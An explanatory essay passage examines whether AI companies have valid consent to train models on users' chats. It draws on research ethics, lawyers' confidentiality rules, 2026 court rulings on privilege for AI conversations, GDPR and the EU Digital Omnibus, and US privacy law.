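Kramer and colleagues wrote that the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which users accept when they open an account, and that this constituted informed consent. Many people disagreed. According to *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, the two main complaints were that users had given no consent beyond the standard terms and that the study had not gone through meaningful outside ethical review.

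The record of that review is confusing. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, told Retraction Watch that the researchers had claimed in their letter to have approval from Cornell University's review board for a "pre-existing dataset". Cornell said the project did not fall under its programme for protecting research subjects, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

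The journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) but did not retract the paper. Verma noted that the Common Rule generally treats informed consent and a chance to opt out as best practice, but that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. He was still concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with those principles. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, Facebook could have satisfied the rules that applied to it without getting real authorisation from its users.

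Training on chats is in some ways easier to defend than Facebook's experiment, which changed what people saw to find out how it affected them. Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users Faces Blowback* notes that they had no chance to opt out. A training switch lets users refuse, and reusing an old chat doesn't manipulate the person who wrote it. But training is more intrusive in that people at AI companies and their contractors read some of the chats, whereas Facebook's researchers did not see the text of the posts because software counted the emotional words.

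### Is training research at all?

AI companies could argue that the comparison with medicine and medical research doesn't apply, because they are improving a product, not doing research, and nobody risks a physical injury such as paralysis.

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". There is a good case that much ordinary training on user conversations would fall outside this definition, even if a federal agency paid for it. Making the next chatbot better at explaining hospital letters, for example, probably doesn't qualify. Some uses of chats might, since Anthropic reserves the right to use flagged conversations to advance its safety research.

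The definition has a practical purpose, because without some such limit a shop might need a review board's approval to rearrange its shelves. However, it depends on what an activity is meant to produce, not on what it does to people. Facebook could have hidden the same posts from the same users purely to improve its news feed, and those users would have had much the same reasons to want a choice. Companies don't need a review board for training because training isn't research, but that doesn't show that users have agreed to it.

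The argument from lower risk is better, and the Common Rule already relaxes some requirements for low-risk research. Researchers need to explain compensation for injury only when a study involves more than minimal risk. A single experienced reviewer can approve some low-risk studies, and taste tests of wholesome food are exempt. HHS says in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* that it is considering more exemptions for certain low-risk research, and APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) lists the change at the proposed-rule stage.

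But lower risk doesn't always remove the need to ask for consent. The Common Rule exempts brief, harmless tasks, such as playing an online game, only if the adult agrees beforehand. A company that wants to skip that step needs both a low risk of harm and chats that nobody can readily trace to a person. Outsiders currently have little way to check whether the company's filters achieve that.

### Research consent compared with the training switch

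The table compares research consent under the Common Rule, when no exemption or waiver applies, with a consumer training setting that is on by default. The company details are those described earlier, and the details for Google are from May 2025.

| Element | Research consent | Training switch on by default |
|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | Each identifiable person the information is about, or a legal representative | The account holder only |
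| Act of agreement | Usually a signature before the research begins | None in ChatGPT; a response to a screen with training already selected for existing Claude users in 2025 |
| Key information | Comes first, in a form that helps people decide | Often in settings and help pages |
| Purpose | An explanation of the study, or of the types of research under broad consent | General aims such as improving models |
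| Risks | A description of those that are reasonably foreseeable | Advice on help pages to be careful with sensitive information |
| Cost of refusing | No penalty or loss of benefits otherwise due | None of this kind in ChatGPT or Claude; loss of saved chats in Gemini |
| Stopping later | Allowed at any time without penalty | Allowed, but finished models do not change |
| Independent review | A board with at least one outside member | None required for the switch to take effect |

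Medical research and AI training differ less on withdrawing consent than they seem to. Medical researchers don't promise to undo research either, and under the Declaration of Taipei, withdrawal applies only to future use. Anthropic's opt-out comes fairly close to that standard, but OpenAI's falls short because it covers only new conversations.

Low risk could justify dropping the signature, and perhaps the review board for routine training. It is a much weaker reason for leaving the key information on a help page or preselecting the answer, since the company would lose little by asking a short, neutral question except the chats of people who said no. Wanting to avoid those refusals is close to Spence's reason for not mentioning paralysis, which was that the warning might deter patients from surgery they needed.

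## What must a lawyer obtain before using a client's information?

Suppose the mother believes the hospital missed her cancer a year earlier, and hires a lawyer. She gives him the letter her daughter photographed, and he wants a chatbot to summarise it along with a thousand pages of medical records. The AI company could train on the daughter's upload until she stopped it, but the lawyer needs a reason that permits him to share the same letter before he passes it to anyone.

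### Confidentiality as the starting point

American lawyers' duties come largely from the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, writes these rules, and each state adopts them with its own changes. Rule 1.6 forbids a lawyer from revealing any information relating to a client's case unless the client gives informed consent, a listed exception applies (such as preventing someone's death), or the work itself implies permission. For example, the mother's lawyer doesn't need separate consent to mention her diagnosis in a claim against the hospital.

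Rule 1.0(e), quoted in Hinshaw's *Lawyers' Lawyer Newsletter* (2021), defines informed consent as a person's agreement to a proposed course of conduct after the lawyer has given "adequate information and explanation" about its material risks and the reasonably available alternatives. The resemblance to medicine is deliberate. According to the North Carolina State Bar's *Why informed consent?*, the older rules required only "consultation", a word the drafting commission thought lawyers did not understand well. *Informed Consent in the Practice of Law* explains that the ABA replaced it in 2002 with a term lawyers already knew from medical cases.

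According to the comments on the rule, as published by the D.C. Bar, a lawyer usually needs an affirmative response and generally may not treat silence as consent. But the lawyer may infer consent from the conduct of someone who already has reasonably adequate information. An AI company could try to rely on that exception, because a user who read a clear account of training and kept typing might well be consenting by conduct. The company would still need grounds for thinking the user had that information, and an unchanged setting doesn't provide them.

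Rule 1.8(b) covers using information, as opposed to revealing it. A lawyer may not use what he learns from a client to the client's disadvantage unless she gives informed consent. For example, if a client plans to buy several parcels of land, the lawyer may not buy one of them first, according to the ABA's comment on the rule. The comment allows uses that don't harm the client. If a lawyer learns, while working for one client, how a government agency interprets a trade law, he may use that knowledge for his other clients.

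This is probably the best analogy to an AI company in the legal rules. A lawyer who gets better at medical negligence cases by handling the mother's will serve later clients better, and nobody thinks he needs her permission to gain experience. The analogy works as long as he keeps only general lessons and not the facts of her case, which Rule 1.6 still protects. A company that trains on her letter hopes its model will also keep only general lessons, but it can't be sure that the model has done so.

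A client's consent isn't always enough, even when freely given. Under Rule 1.7(b), a lawyer with a conflict of interest may often proceed if every affected client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing. But the lawyer must also reasonably believe he can represent each of them competently, and he may never bring one client's claim against another in the same litigation. The mother's lawyer therefore couldn't also defend the hospital in her case, even with her written consent. Training on chats rarely sets a company against a user so directly. Still, the consent rule for lawyers is far more demanding than the one for AI companies, and it also requires safeguards beyond consent.

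### Formal Opinion 512

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory, but state regulators and law firms often cite it.

Before using an AI tool, a lawyer must first find out who might see what he types, by reading the terms of use and privacy policy or asking someone who has. He then weighs how likely disclosure is, how sensitive the information is, how hard safeguards would be to add, and how much they would interfere with the work. If he enters nothing about the client and asks only for a general list of questions to put to a cancer specialist, he doesn't need the client's consent.

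The answer changes if he wants to enter the mother's records into what the committee calls a "self-learning" tool, which learns from what people enter. The committee worried that such a tool might reveal one client's information in response to someone else's prompt. It saw this risk even in a tool used by only one firm, because a colleague on another case might receive the information and pass it on without realising where it came from. If a tool's design could lead its output to disclose client information, directly or indirectly, the lawyer must get informed consent before entering that information.

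The committee also set out what the lawyer must tell the client, in a passage reproduced in a guide from the Illinois ARDC, the state's regulator of lawyers. He must give her his best judgment about why he is using the tool and specific information about the risk, including what kinds of information he will disclose and how others might use it against her. He must also explain how the tool would help her case and how likely later users are to get access to her information.

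General wording in an engagement letter, the contract a client signs at the outset, is not enough, and the committee's list suggests why. When the mother signs that letter, the lawyer may not know which records he will want to summarise or which tool he will use, so a sentence saying that the firm "may use AI" doesn't explain what she is risking. Because the objection is to vague wording, the same letter could presumably include a specific explanation.

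Before using a free ChatGPT account with its default settings, the lawyer would have to go through all of this with the mother. The daughter used the same kind of account for the same letter, and her only control was the switch in her settings.

How often lawyers need to ask clients is in dispute. Steve Leben, a law professor and former Kansas appeals judge, argues in *AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession* that the profession has read too much into the opinion. In 1999 the ABA let lawyers use unencrypted email without asking clients, even though email providers' staff could sometimes read it, because law and company policy limited their access. Leben thinks the same reasoning covers a lawyer who pays for a consumer AI service, turns off training, enters only what the task needs and checks the storage terms. He also points out that the committee left cost out of its factors,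 although the ABA's comment on Rule 1.6 includes it. Lawyers working alone usually can't negotiate a private contract with an AI company, as a big firm can.

Leben's reading fits the text of the opinion, which ties the consent requirement to how a particular tool works. It also sharpens the contrast with consumer chatbots. On this reading, the duty to ask the client arises in large part from training, so a lawyer who leaves training on must ask, but one who switches it off may not need to.

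State guidance varies in tone. Leben reports that a 2025 Texas opinion warns lawyers against needlessly avoiding technology that saves clients money, while a Washington opinion from the same year cautions against consumer tools that can't reasonably assure confidentiality. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tells lawyers that they should generally get informed consent before entering confidential client information into a tool "that may present material risks to confidentiality or security". A summary by the law firm Wilson Elser, *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* (2026), omits the qualification about material risks and describes consent as required for AI in general, which is the kind of over-reading Leben complains about.

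When lawyers can't feasibly offer clients a chance to consent or opt out, the Illinois regulator encourages them to compensate with the stronger safeguards found in business products. A consumer who has never opened the settings page hasn't been asked to make that choice and doesn't get those safeguards.

### Are chats with an AI privileged?

People also ask chatbots about their legal problems without involving a lawyer, so no lawyer has a duty to protect them. In 2026, several American courts had to decide how much protection those chats have.

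Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to work out what his defence might be, and FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. His lawyers claimed that attorney-client privilege and the work product doctrine protected the documents. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice from disclosure, and the work product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. In *United States v. Heppner*, federal judge Rakoff (2026) rejected both claims.

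Rakoff held that the privilege claim failed simply because Claude is not a lawyer. He added that the chats were not confidential, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy told users that the company collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. He also found that Heppner had not been seeking legal advice in the required sense, since he had consulted Claude on his own initiative. Rakoff considered this a closer question, because Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it. He did not rely on Anthropic's terms in rejecting the work product claim, which failed because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction and the documents did not reflect their strategy at the time.

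The terms therefore supported the result but were not decisive, and Rakoff read them rather broadly. He cited the February 2025 version, which predates Anthropic's opt-out default, and did not discuss whether Heppner's chats fell under one of the exceptions that then allowed training. He thus counted the possibility of training against a user who may never have permitted it. This may not have changed the outcome, since the clause about disclosure to authorities applied whatever Heppner had chosen.

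Rakoff also said that Claude's users "consent" to the policy. A lawyer who wanted to put the mother's records into a self-learning tool would need much more than a policy like that to get her informed consent. Yet the same policy can apparently be enough for a user to lose her confidentiality. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that the ruling leaves open how a different provider's privacy policy might affect the analysis.

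Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the decision flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would lose privilege too. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the decision, treating the chatbot as a participant in a conversation.

Other courts have been more protective of work product. A week before Rakoff's written opinion, a federal court in Michigan held in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so someone representing herself does not disclose her work to an opponent by typing it into one. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* contrasts this decision with Rakoff's. In June a Texas judge followed *Warner* in protecting a businessman's ChatGPT conversations. However, the National Law Review's *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection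 for AI Chats* (2026) reports that the judge still made the plaintiff disclose which of the other side's documents had gone into the chatbot.

The most useful ruling on training is *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026), a Colorado case in which Archie Morgan was suing a former employer without a lawyer and using AI to prepare. The magistrate judge accepted that popular chatbots collect user data for training but held that this does not automatically waive protection. Nearly everything people do electronically passes through some company's systems, and she did not think people gave up all claim to privacy by having a Gmail account. She wrote that the case for privacy might be even stronger with chatbots, because they encourage people to confide in them. She distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case in which the defendant had lawyers but acted independently of them.

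She was much stricter about the employer's confidential documents. Neither side may enter them into an AI tool unless a contract forbids the provider from training on them, restricts its disclosure of them to others, and lets the party delete them on request. She acknowledged that this excludes most free and cheap tools, which puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage. Morgan could reasonably expect some privacy for his own notes even when he used a tool that might train on them, but he couldn't take that risk with somebody else's information. By that reasoning, the daughter's questions and her mother's letter might deserve different treatment.

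*Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a later case in which deletion proved difficult. Alan Tillman, defending himself against a trademark claim by Airbnb, let OpenAI's Codex read the company's confidential files on his own hard drive. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, but on 2 December 2026 the court held that giving the program access amounted to submitting the files. A court order required him to certify beforehand that he could delete them from the tool. He could erase his own copies, but said he could not vouch for the provider's storage and backups, even though he had a business-level account.

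### Should AI companies owe users a duty of loyalty?

Rakoff wrote that no fiduciary relationship exists, "or could exist", between a user and a platform such as Claude. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, must put another person's interests first within the relationship. Rakoff is right about the usual position today. An AI company has obligations under its contracts and under consumer and privacy law, but it doesn't owe users a lawyer's loyalty simply because they confide in its chatbot. That doesn't settle whether the law could create a similar duty.

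In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, argued that the law should treat large online companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Clients have to tell lawyers sensitive things to get help and can't easily check what lawyers do with them, so the law requires lawyers to be loyal. Balkin argued that people depend on large online companies in much the same way. The companies ask users to trust them, and they know far more about their users than the users know about them.

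These duties would be narrower than a lawyer's. Companies could still make money from personal data, but they could not invite people's trust and then use the data against them. Balkin was partly trying to answer a free-speech objection. The First Amendment already allows American law to restrict what lawyers reveal about clients, and he thought the law could restrict data companies on the same basis.

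Chatbots fit Balkin's description better than the social networks he was mostly writing about, since people tell them about symptoms and lawsuits and get advice in return. His proposal probably wouldn't forbid training. A company might satisfy all three duties if it explained the training plainly and kept personal details out of its models. It would probably breach at least one of them if it encouraged the daughter to confide and then released a model that repeated her mother's letter to strangers.

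Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia University criticized the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Their main argument is that directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and can't also be loyal to users if the company earns its money by tracking them and holding their attention. Doctors and lawyers have conflicts too, but their livelihood doesn't normally depend on working against the people they advise. Khan and Pozen also found the proposed duties vague. The duties would change little if interpreted weakly, but a strong interpretation would outlaw the business model that Balkin seemed willing to leave in place. They feared that the flattering title of fiduciary would distract lawmakers from more direct remedies, such as breaking up dominant companies or banning certain kinds of advertising.

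Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders, as other regulation does. He saw no reason governments couldn't enforce competition law as well. In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, the corporate law scholar Andrew Tuch also rejected the claim that the proposal conflicts with corporate law. Investment advisers, for example, can owe fiduciary duties to clients even when they belong to companies with shareholders.

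The replies seem right on the legal point, but they do less to answer the worry about incentives. A company that benefits from every extra chat will tend to interpret loyalty narrowly, and users can't inspect a training run to catch it. That worry is weaker for training than for the targeted advertising Khan and Pozen had in mind, because a user who pays for a chatbot and the company that provides it both want it to improve. Their interests conflict when the company trains on details the user wanted to keep private, or trains the model to keep people talking longer than is good for them.

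A duty of loyalty would also apply whether or not users had read the terms, which is much of its appeal if most users never do. In 2018 a group of Democratic senators proposed the Data Care Act, which would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online companies, but Congress did not pass it.

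## What does data protection law require?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the European Union (EU) since May 2018. It gives AI companies duties that apply whether or not a user has read the terms. Personal data is any information about an identifiable living person, so if the two women live in the EU, the GDPR protects the mother as well as the daughter, even though the mother has no account.

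The GDPR requires a company to have one of six legal grounds before it uses personal data. Consent is one, and the GDPR sets a high standard for it. AI companies mostly rely on a different ground, legitimate interests, so they don't have to meet that standard.

### The GDPR's definition of consent

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign that a person agrees, given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The company must be able to prove that the person consented.

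Consent is freely given only if the person has a real choice and can refuse or withdraw without losing out. Regulators are suspicious when a company makes its service conditional on consent to something the service doesn't need. A chatbot can answer a question without the company training on it, so a company that told users to accept training or leave would struggle to show that they had agreed freely. In May 2025, people who refused to let Google train on their chats lost their saved chats, so Google would have had a similar problem if it had relied on consent.

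Consent must also be specific, so one tap can't cover several unrelated purposes. The daughter might let a company use her chat to train a safety classifier but not to choose advertisements, and the company would have to let her agree to one without the other. The GDPR's preamble is less strict about scientific research. It lets people consent to a whole area of study when the exact purposes can't yet be stated, provided the research follows recognised ethical standards. An AI company could try to describe its training as scientific research, but it would still have to meet those standards.

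The daughter's consent is informed only if she knows at least who will use the data and for what. The company must ask in plain language and keep the request separate from its other terms. It must also tell her beforehand that she can withdraw, and make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. If she agreed with one tap in a pop-up, she shouldn't have to find a separate privacy website to withdraw. As under the Declaration of Taipei, withdrawing affects only future use and doesn't make earlier training unlawful.

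The best-known ruling on what counts as unambiguous consent involved an online prize draw that a German company, Planet49, ran in 2013. The entry form had two checkboxes. To enter, players had to tick the first, which allowed sponsors to contact them. Planet49 had already ticked the second, which allowed an analytics service to track them with cookies, small files that a website stores on a visitor's device. A federation of consumer groups sued. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent.

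The judges reasoned that nobody can tell whether a person who leaves a pre-ticked box ticked has agreed to anything, because she may not have read the text beside it or even noticed it. Players had also pressed a button to enter the draw, but this showed only that they wanted to enter.

By this reasoning, existing users who pressed "Accept" on Anthropic's 2025 pop-up with the training switch already on would not have given valid consent. ChatGPT's default is even further from the standard, because someone who never opens the settings has made no choice about training.

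### Why companies can still use an opt-out

Planet49 needed consent because a separate European law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires it for most cookies, but no equivalent rule requires it for training on chats. Europeans therefore see a consent banner before a website tracks their visit, but often not before a company trains on their chatbot conversations.

Under the "legitimate interests" ground, a company may use personal data without asking if it has a good enough reason and the people affected don't have a stronger interest in preventing it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national regulators, explained how this applies to AI after Ireland's regulator asked for a common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) asks each national regulator to check whether the company's interest is legitimate, whether the company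 needs the data to pursue it, and whether the interests of the people in the data outweigh it. The opinion does not rank any legal ground above another or approve any particular company's training.

The company must have a lawful interest that it can state precisely and that is real rather than speculative. The EDPB cites developing a chatbot to assist users as an example of an interest that may qualify, so most companies should be able to meet this requirement. Explaining hospital letters more clearly would probably qualify. Anthropic's stated interest in ensuring that AI benefits society seems too vague on its own.

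**Necessity.** Training on the chat must serve that interest, and the company must not have a less intrusive way to pursue it, such as one that uses no personal data. The model can learn to explain a staging code without the mother's name or date of birth, so the company should at least remove those. It might also be able to use invented letters or chats from volunteers instead.

A company would probably reply that invented letters don't show how frightened relatives really ask questions, and repeat the argument it might give a review board about volunteers. These arguments could succeed if the company had evidence for them, because the EDPB asks whether the alternatives would achieve the purpose "just as effectively".

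The regulator then applies a balancing test, which weighs the company's interest against the interests of the people in the data. It considers how private the information is, how much of it the company uses, what harm could follow, and whether people would reasonably expect this use. Benefits to users count too, so the company could point out that the daughter got a better answer because the company had trained its model on earlier chats.

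The daughter's expectations are a harder issue for the company. The EDPB says that a line in a privacy policy doesn't by itself mean that people can reasonably expect the training it describes. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' rights when the processing was extensive and users could not reasonably expect it, especially if the user was a child. But the company deals directly with the daughter, unlike her mother, and can easily use the screen where she types to tell her about training.

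If the balance is going against the company, it can add safeguards beyond those the law already demands. The EDPB's examples include:

- replacing names and email addresses with fake ones
- waiting for a time between collecting chats and training on them, so that people can object
- offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts
- letting people report that a model has reproduced their data

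In European law, then, the training switch can be a safeguard that helps the company pass the balancing test, even if it doesn't show that anyone agreed. But it should count for little if most users never see it, because a safeguard they don't know about gives them hardly any control.

A company would probably pass the test for a chat about recipes. Whether it would pass for the cancer chat is much more doubtful, even before applying the special rules on health data. But companies generally assess training as a whole, not chat by chat, so low-risk chats can make the programme look more harmless than it is for the people it could harm most.

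### The right to object

When a company relies on legitimate interests, people have a right to object, and the GDPR requires the company to draw attention to this right clearly and separately from other information. The right is limited because a person must object for reasons relating to her own situation, and the company may continue if it shows compelling grounds that outweigh hers. A setting that lets users turn off training without giving a reason offers them more than this right does.

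In another respect, OpenAI's switch gives them less than the right to object does, because it covers only new conversations, while the right covers any personal data the company is still using. A European user could therefore also object to training on last month's chat. OpenAI might answer that it has de-identified the chat and can no longer find it. The mother can object too, in principle, but she would first have to learn that the company had her letter.

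### Stricter rules for health data

The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not on the list. A company that trains on the letter needs an exception as well as an ordinary legal ground.

One exception is explicit consent, but the daughter can't give consent for her mother's diagnosis. Another covers information that the person has "manifestly made public", but the mother hasn't made her diagnosis public. A third covers scientific research, but it depends on further EU or national law with safeguards. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court of Justice added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set.

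On a strict reading, training on the letter while it still identifies the mother is therefore unlawful without her explicit consent. A company could avoid this requirement by making the text truly anonymous, since the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. Removing her name might not be enough, just as under the Common Rule.

Companies also warn users not to share sensitive information. Christakis argues that giving this warning while designing a product that invites such information risks making users responsible for the company's compliance, and he cites the EDPB for the same concern. The warning would be particularly useless to the mother. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health. The company would not train on these chats or use them for advertising, and encryption and other technical limits would restrict what its staff could read.

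### The Cologne ruling on Meta

One German court has read the rules more permissively. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on what European adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. A consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start.

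The judges accepted that developing AI was a legitimate interest and that Meta had no equally effective alternative. In the balancing test, they gave weight to the posts already being public and therefore findable through search engines. Meta had told users in advance, planned to remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and let people opt out or make their posts private.

Some of the posts would inevitably contain health data. The court held that users who had put their own health information in a public post had made it public. For other people mentioned in posts, the court drew on an earlier ruling about search engines and held that the prohibition applied only once the person asked Meta to remove the information. This comparison is open to criticism because removing a fact from a trained model is harder than removing a link from search results.

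AI companies can use parts of this reasoning, particularly on the value of an opt-out. But the ruling covered only public posts, and the daughter's letter was never public. The court also assessed the case quickly and provisionally, because the proceedings were urgent.

### The Italian case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, took the strongest action against a chatbot company. In March 2023 it temporarily blocked ChatGPT from using Italians' data. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Among other things, it found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before it started using personal data.

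The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI on 18 March 2026 because the wrong country's regulator had made it. The regulator in the member state where a company has its EU base normally leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its base on 15 February 2024, after the Garante opened its case but before it imposed the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete by that date. The court held instead that the Garante should have passed the file to Ireland, as other regulators had done.

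The judge did not need to decide OpenAI's nine other objections, including one about the legal ground for training, so OpenAI won without showing that its training was lawful. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine had been Europe's only final GDPR enforcement decision on generative AI.

If a regulator finds that a company trained a model unlawfully, it can impose a fine or, in a serious case, order the company to delete the training data or even the model. Whether later use of the model is lawful depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data. In the EDPB's view, if the company has made the model anonymous, the unlawful training doesn't make later use unlawful. Companies therefore have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous. The EDPB accepts this claim only if the chance of getting personal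 data out of the model, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would have explicitly confirmed that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI.

Member states changed their position on this more than once. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the Council, which represents them, had rejected the article in a draft. A draft the next month brought the idea back, according to *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026). In September, industry groups complained in their *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the draft mentioned legitimate interests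 only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, and asked for an article instead.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position, which includes a new Article 88bis on AI. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that companies could use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, with safeguards and a right to object.

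Critics and supporters disagree about how much this would change. *AI*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, calls the proposed article "digital expropriation" and says that companies' interests would automatically prevail. Cornelißen argues that the balancing test would remain because it is part of the legal ground the article refers to. That reading seems better, but noyb's concern is reasonable. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, a joint opinion with the EU institutions' own data protection supervisor, considered a special article unnecessary because companies can already rely on legitimate interests in some cases. If the article isn't needed to permit that, courts may conclude that legislators meant it to favour the companies.

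The Council's proposal on health data could matter more. It would create a new exception allowing such data to remain in training material if it was there only incidentally and the company had not set out to collect it. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The daughter's letter might qualify, since the company didn't ask for it. But a company that trains on millions of chats knows that some will contain diagnoses, so it isn't obvious that their presence is incidental.

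The Council may also have weakened the right to object. PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* reports that the Commission's recitals mentioned an unconditional right. The Council's text refers to the existing right, which depends on a person's reasons.

None of this was law by December 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The Parliament may be hard to predict, since its political camps were still far apart in October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The Council wasn't unanimous either. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia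 voted against the text, though noyb says that Germany supported it.

### Notice and choice in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and much of American privacy protection grew out of that power. Under the resulting system, usually called notice and choice, a company publishes a privacy policy and must keep to it, and consumers decide whether to use the service. A company whose policy says it trains on chats breaks no promise by doing so. Unlike in Europe, it generally doesn't have to show that its reasons outweigh the user's interests.

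California goes further. King and colleagues list six rights under the California Consumer Privacy Act:

- to know what information a company has collected
- to correct it
- to delete it
- to opt out of its sale or sharing
- to limit the use of sensitive information
- to receive equal treatment after using these rights

No right on the list lets a user stop a company from training its own model on her chats. Opting out of "sale or sharing" doesn't help, because a company that trains in-house isn't selling the chats, and "sharing" here refers to a kind of targeted advertising. The right to limit the use of sensitive information seems more likely to protect the hospital letter, but the law lets companies keep using such information to improve their services, and a company would surely argue that training does that.

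California's definition of consent is strict and resembles Europe's. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count, and neither does agreement that a company obtains through manipulative design. As in Europe, a weakness is that companies need consent in only some situations.

Some states are stricter than California about health information. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, requires consent before a company collects or uses a consumer's health data for anything beyond the service the consumer requested. Training a later model seems to go beyond answering the daughter's question, which is the service she requested. If the mother lived in Washington, the company would probably need her consent unless it had properly de-identified the letter.

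### The FTC and AI training

FTC staff warned in February 2024 that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. The agency had already applied the same principle in cases unrelated to AI, where it held that a company can't collect data under one promise and then quietly change the promise for data it already has.

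Anthropic's 2025 change mostly avoided this problem because its pop-up told existing users about the new terms, which did not apply to dormant chats. Critics have a stronger case that the preselected switch is a manipulative design, which the FTC can also treat as deceptive.

When a company has obtained data wrongly, the FTC can make it delete what it built with the data. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. It told customers it would not apply facial recognition unless they turned the feature on, but for most of them the feature was on by default and could not be turned off. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from the photos. King and colleagues count three companies that the FTC has required to delete both data and algorithms.

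These orders are probably a better deterrent than a modest fine, because a company that only pays a fine can keep the benefit. But Everalbum was a small company with a specialised product. A large chatbot model may have learned from millions of people's chats, most of them lawfully obtained, and deleting it because of the minority that were not would be drastic. The FTC would also first have to find a broken promise or an unfair practice, which is much harder when the company's policy says that it trains on chats. In 2025 King and colleagues found that the FTC had not yet acted against a large language model developer for privacy violations.

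The agency has since begun to investigate two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, for possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News (October 2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency had demanded documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency had not accused either company of training unlawfully, and the safety incidents seem to have been its main concern.

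### New duties to disclose training

California is one of two states that now require companies to disclose more about training. Its AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. King and colleagues expect the law to achieve little because it requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce. A user might learn from a summary that a model's training data included user conversations, but not whether it included their own.

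Connecticut's rule is closer to what users need. Since July 2026, companies covered by the state's privacy law must state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. Users can learn this if they read the notice, but neither rule gives them a new right to refuse.

### South Korea's chatbot case

South Korea's regulator dealt with training on private conversations before ChatGPT existed. In December 2020, Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot it had trained on about 9.4 billion messages from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. About 600,000 people had uploaded these messages to the company's other apps, one of which analysed couples' messages for signs of affection.

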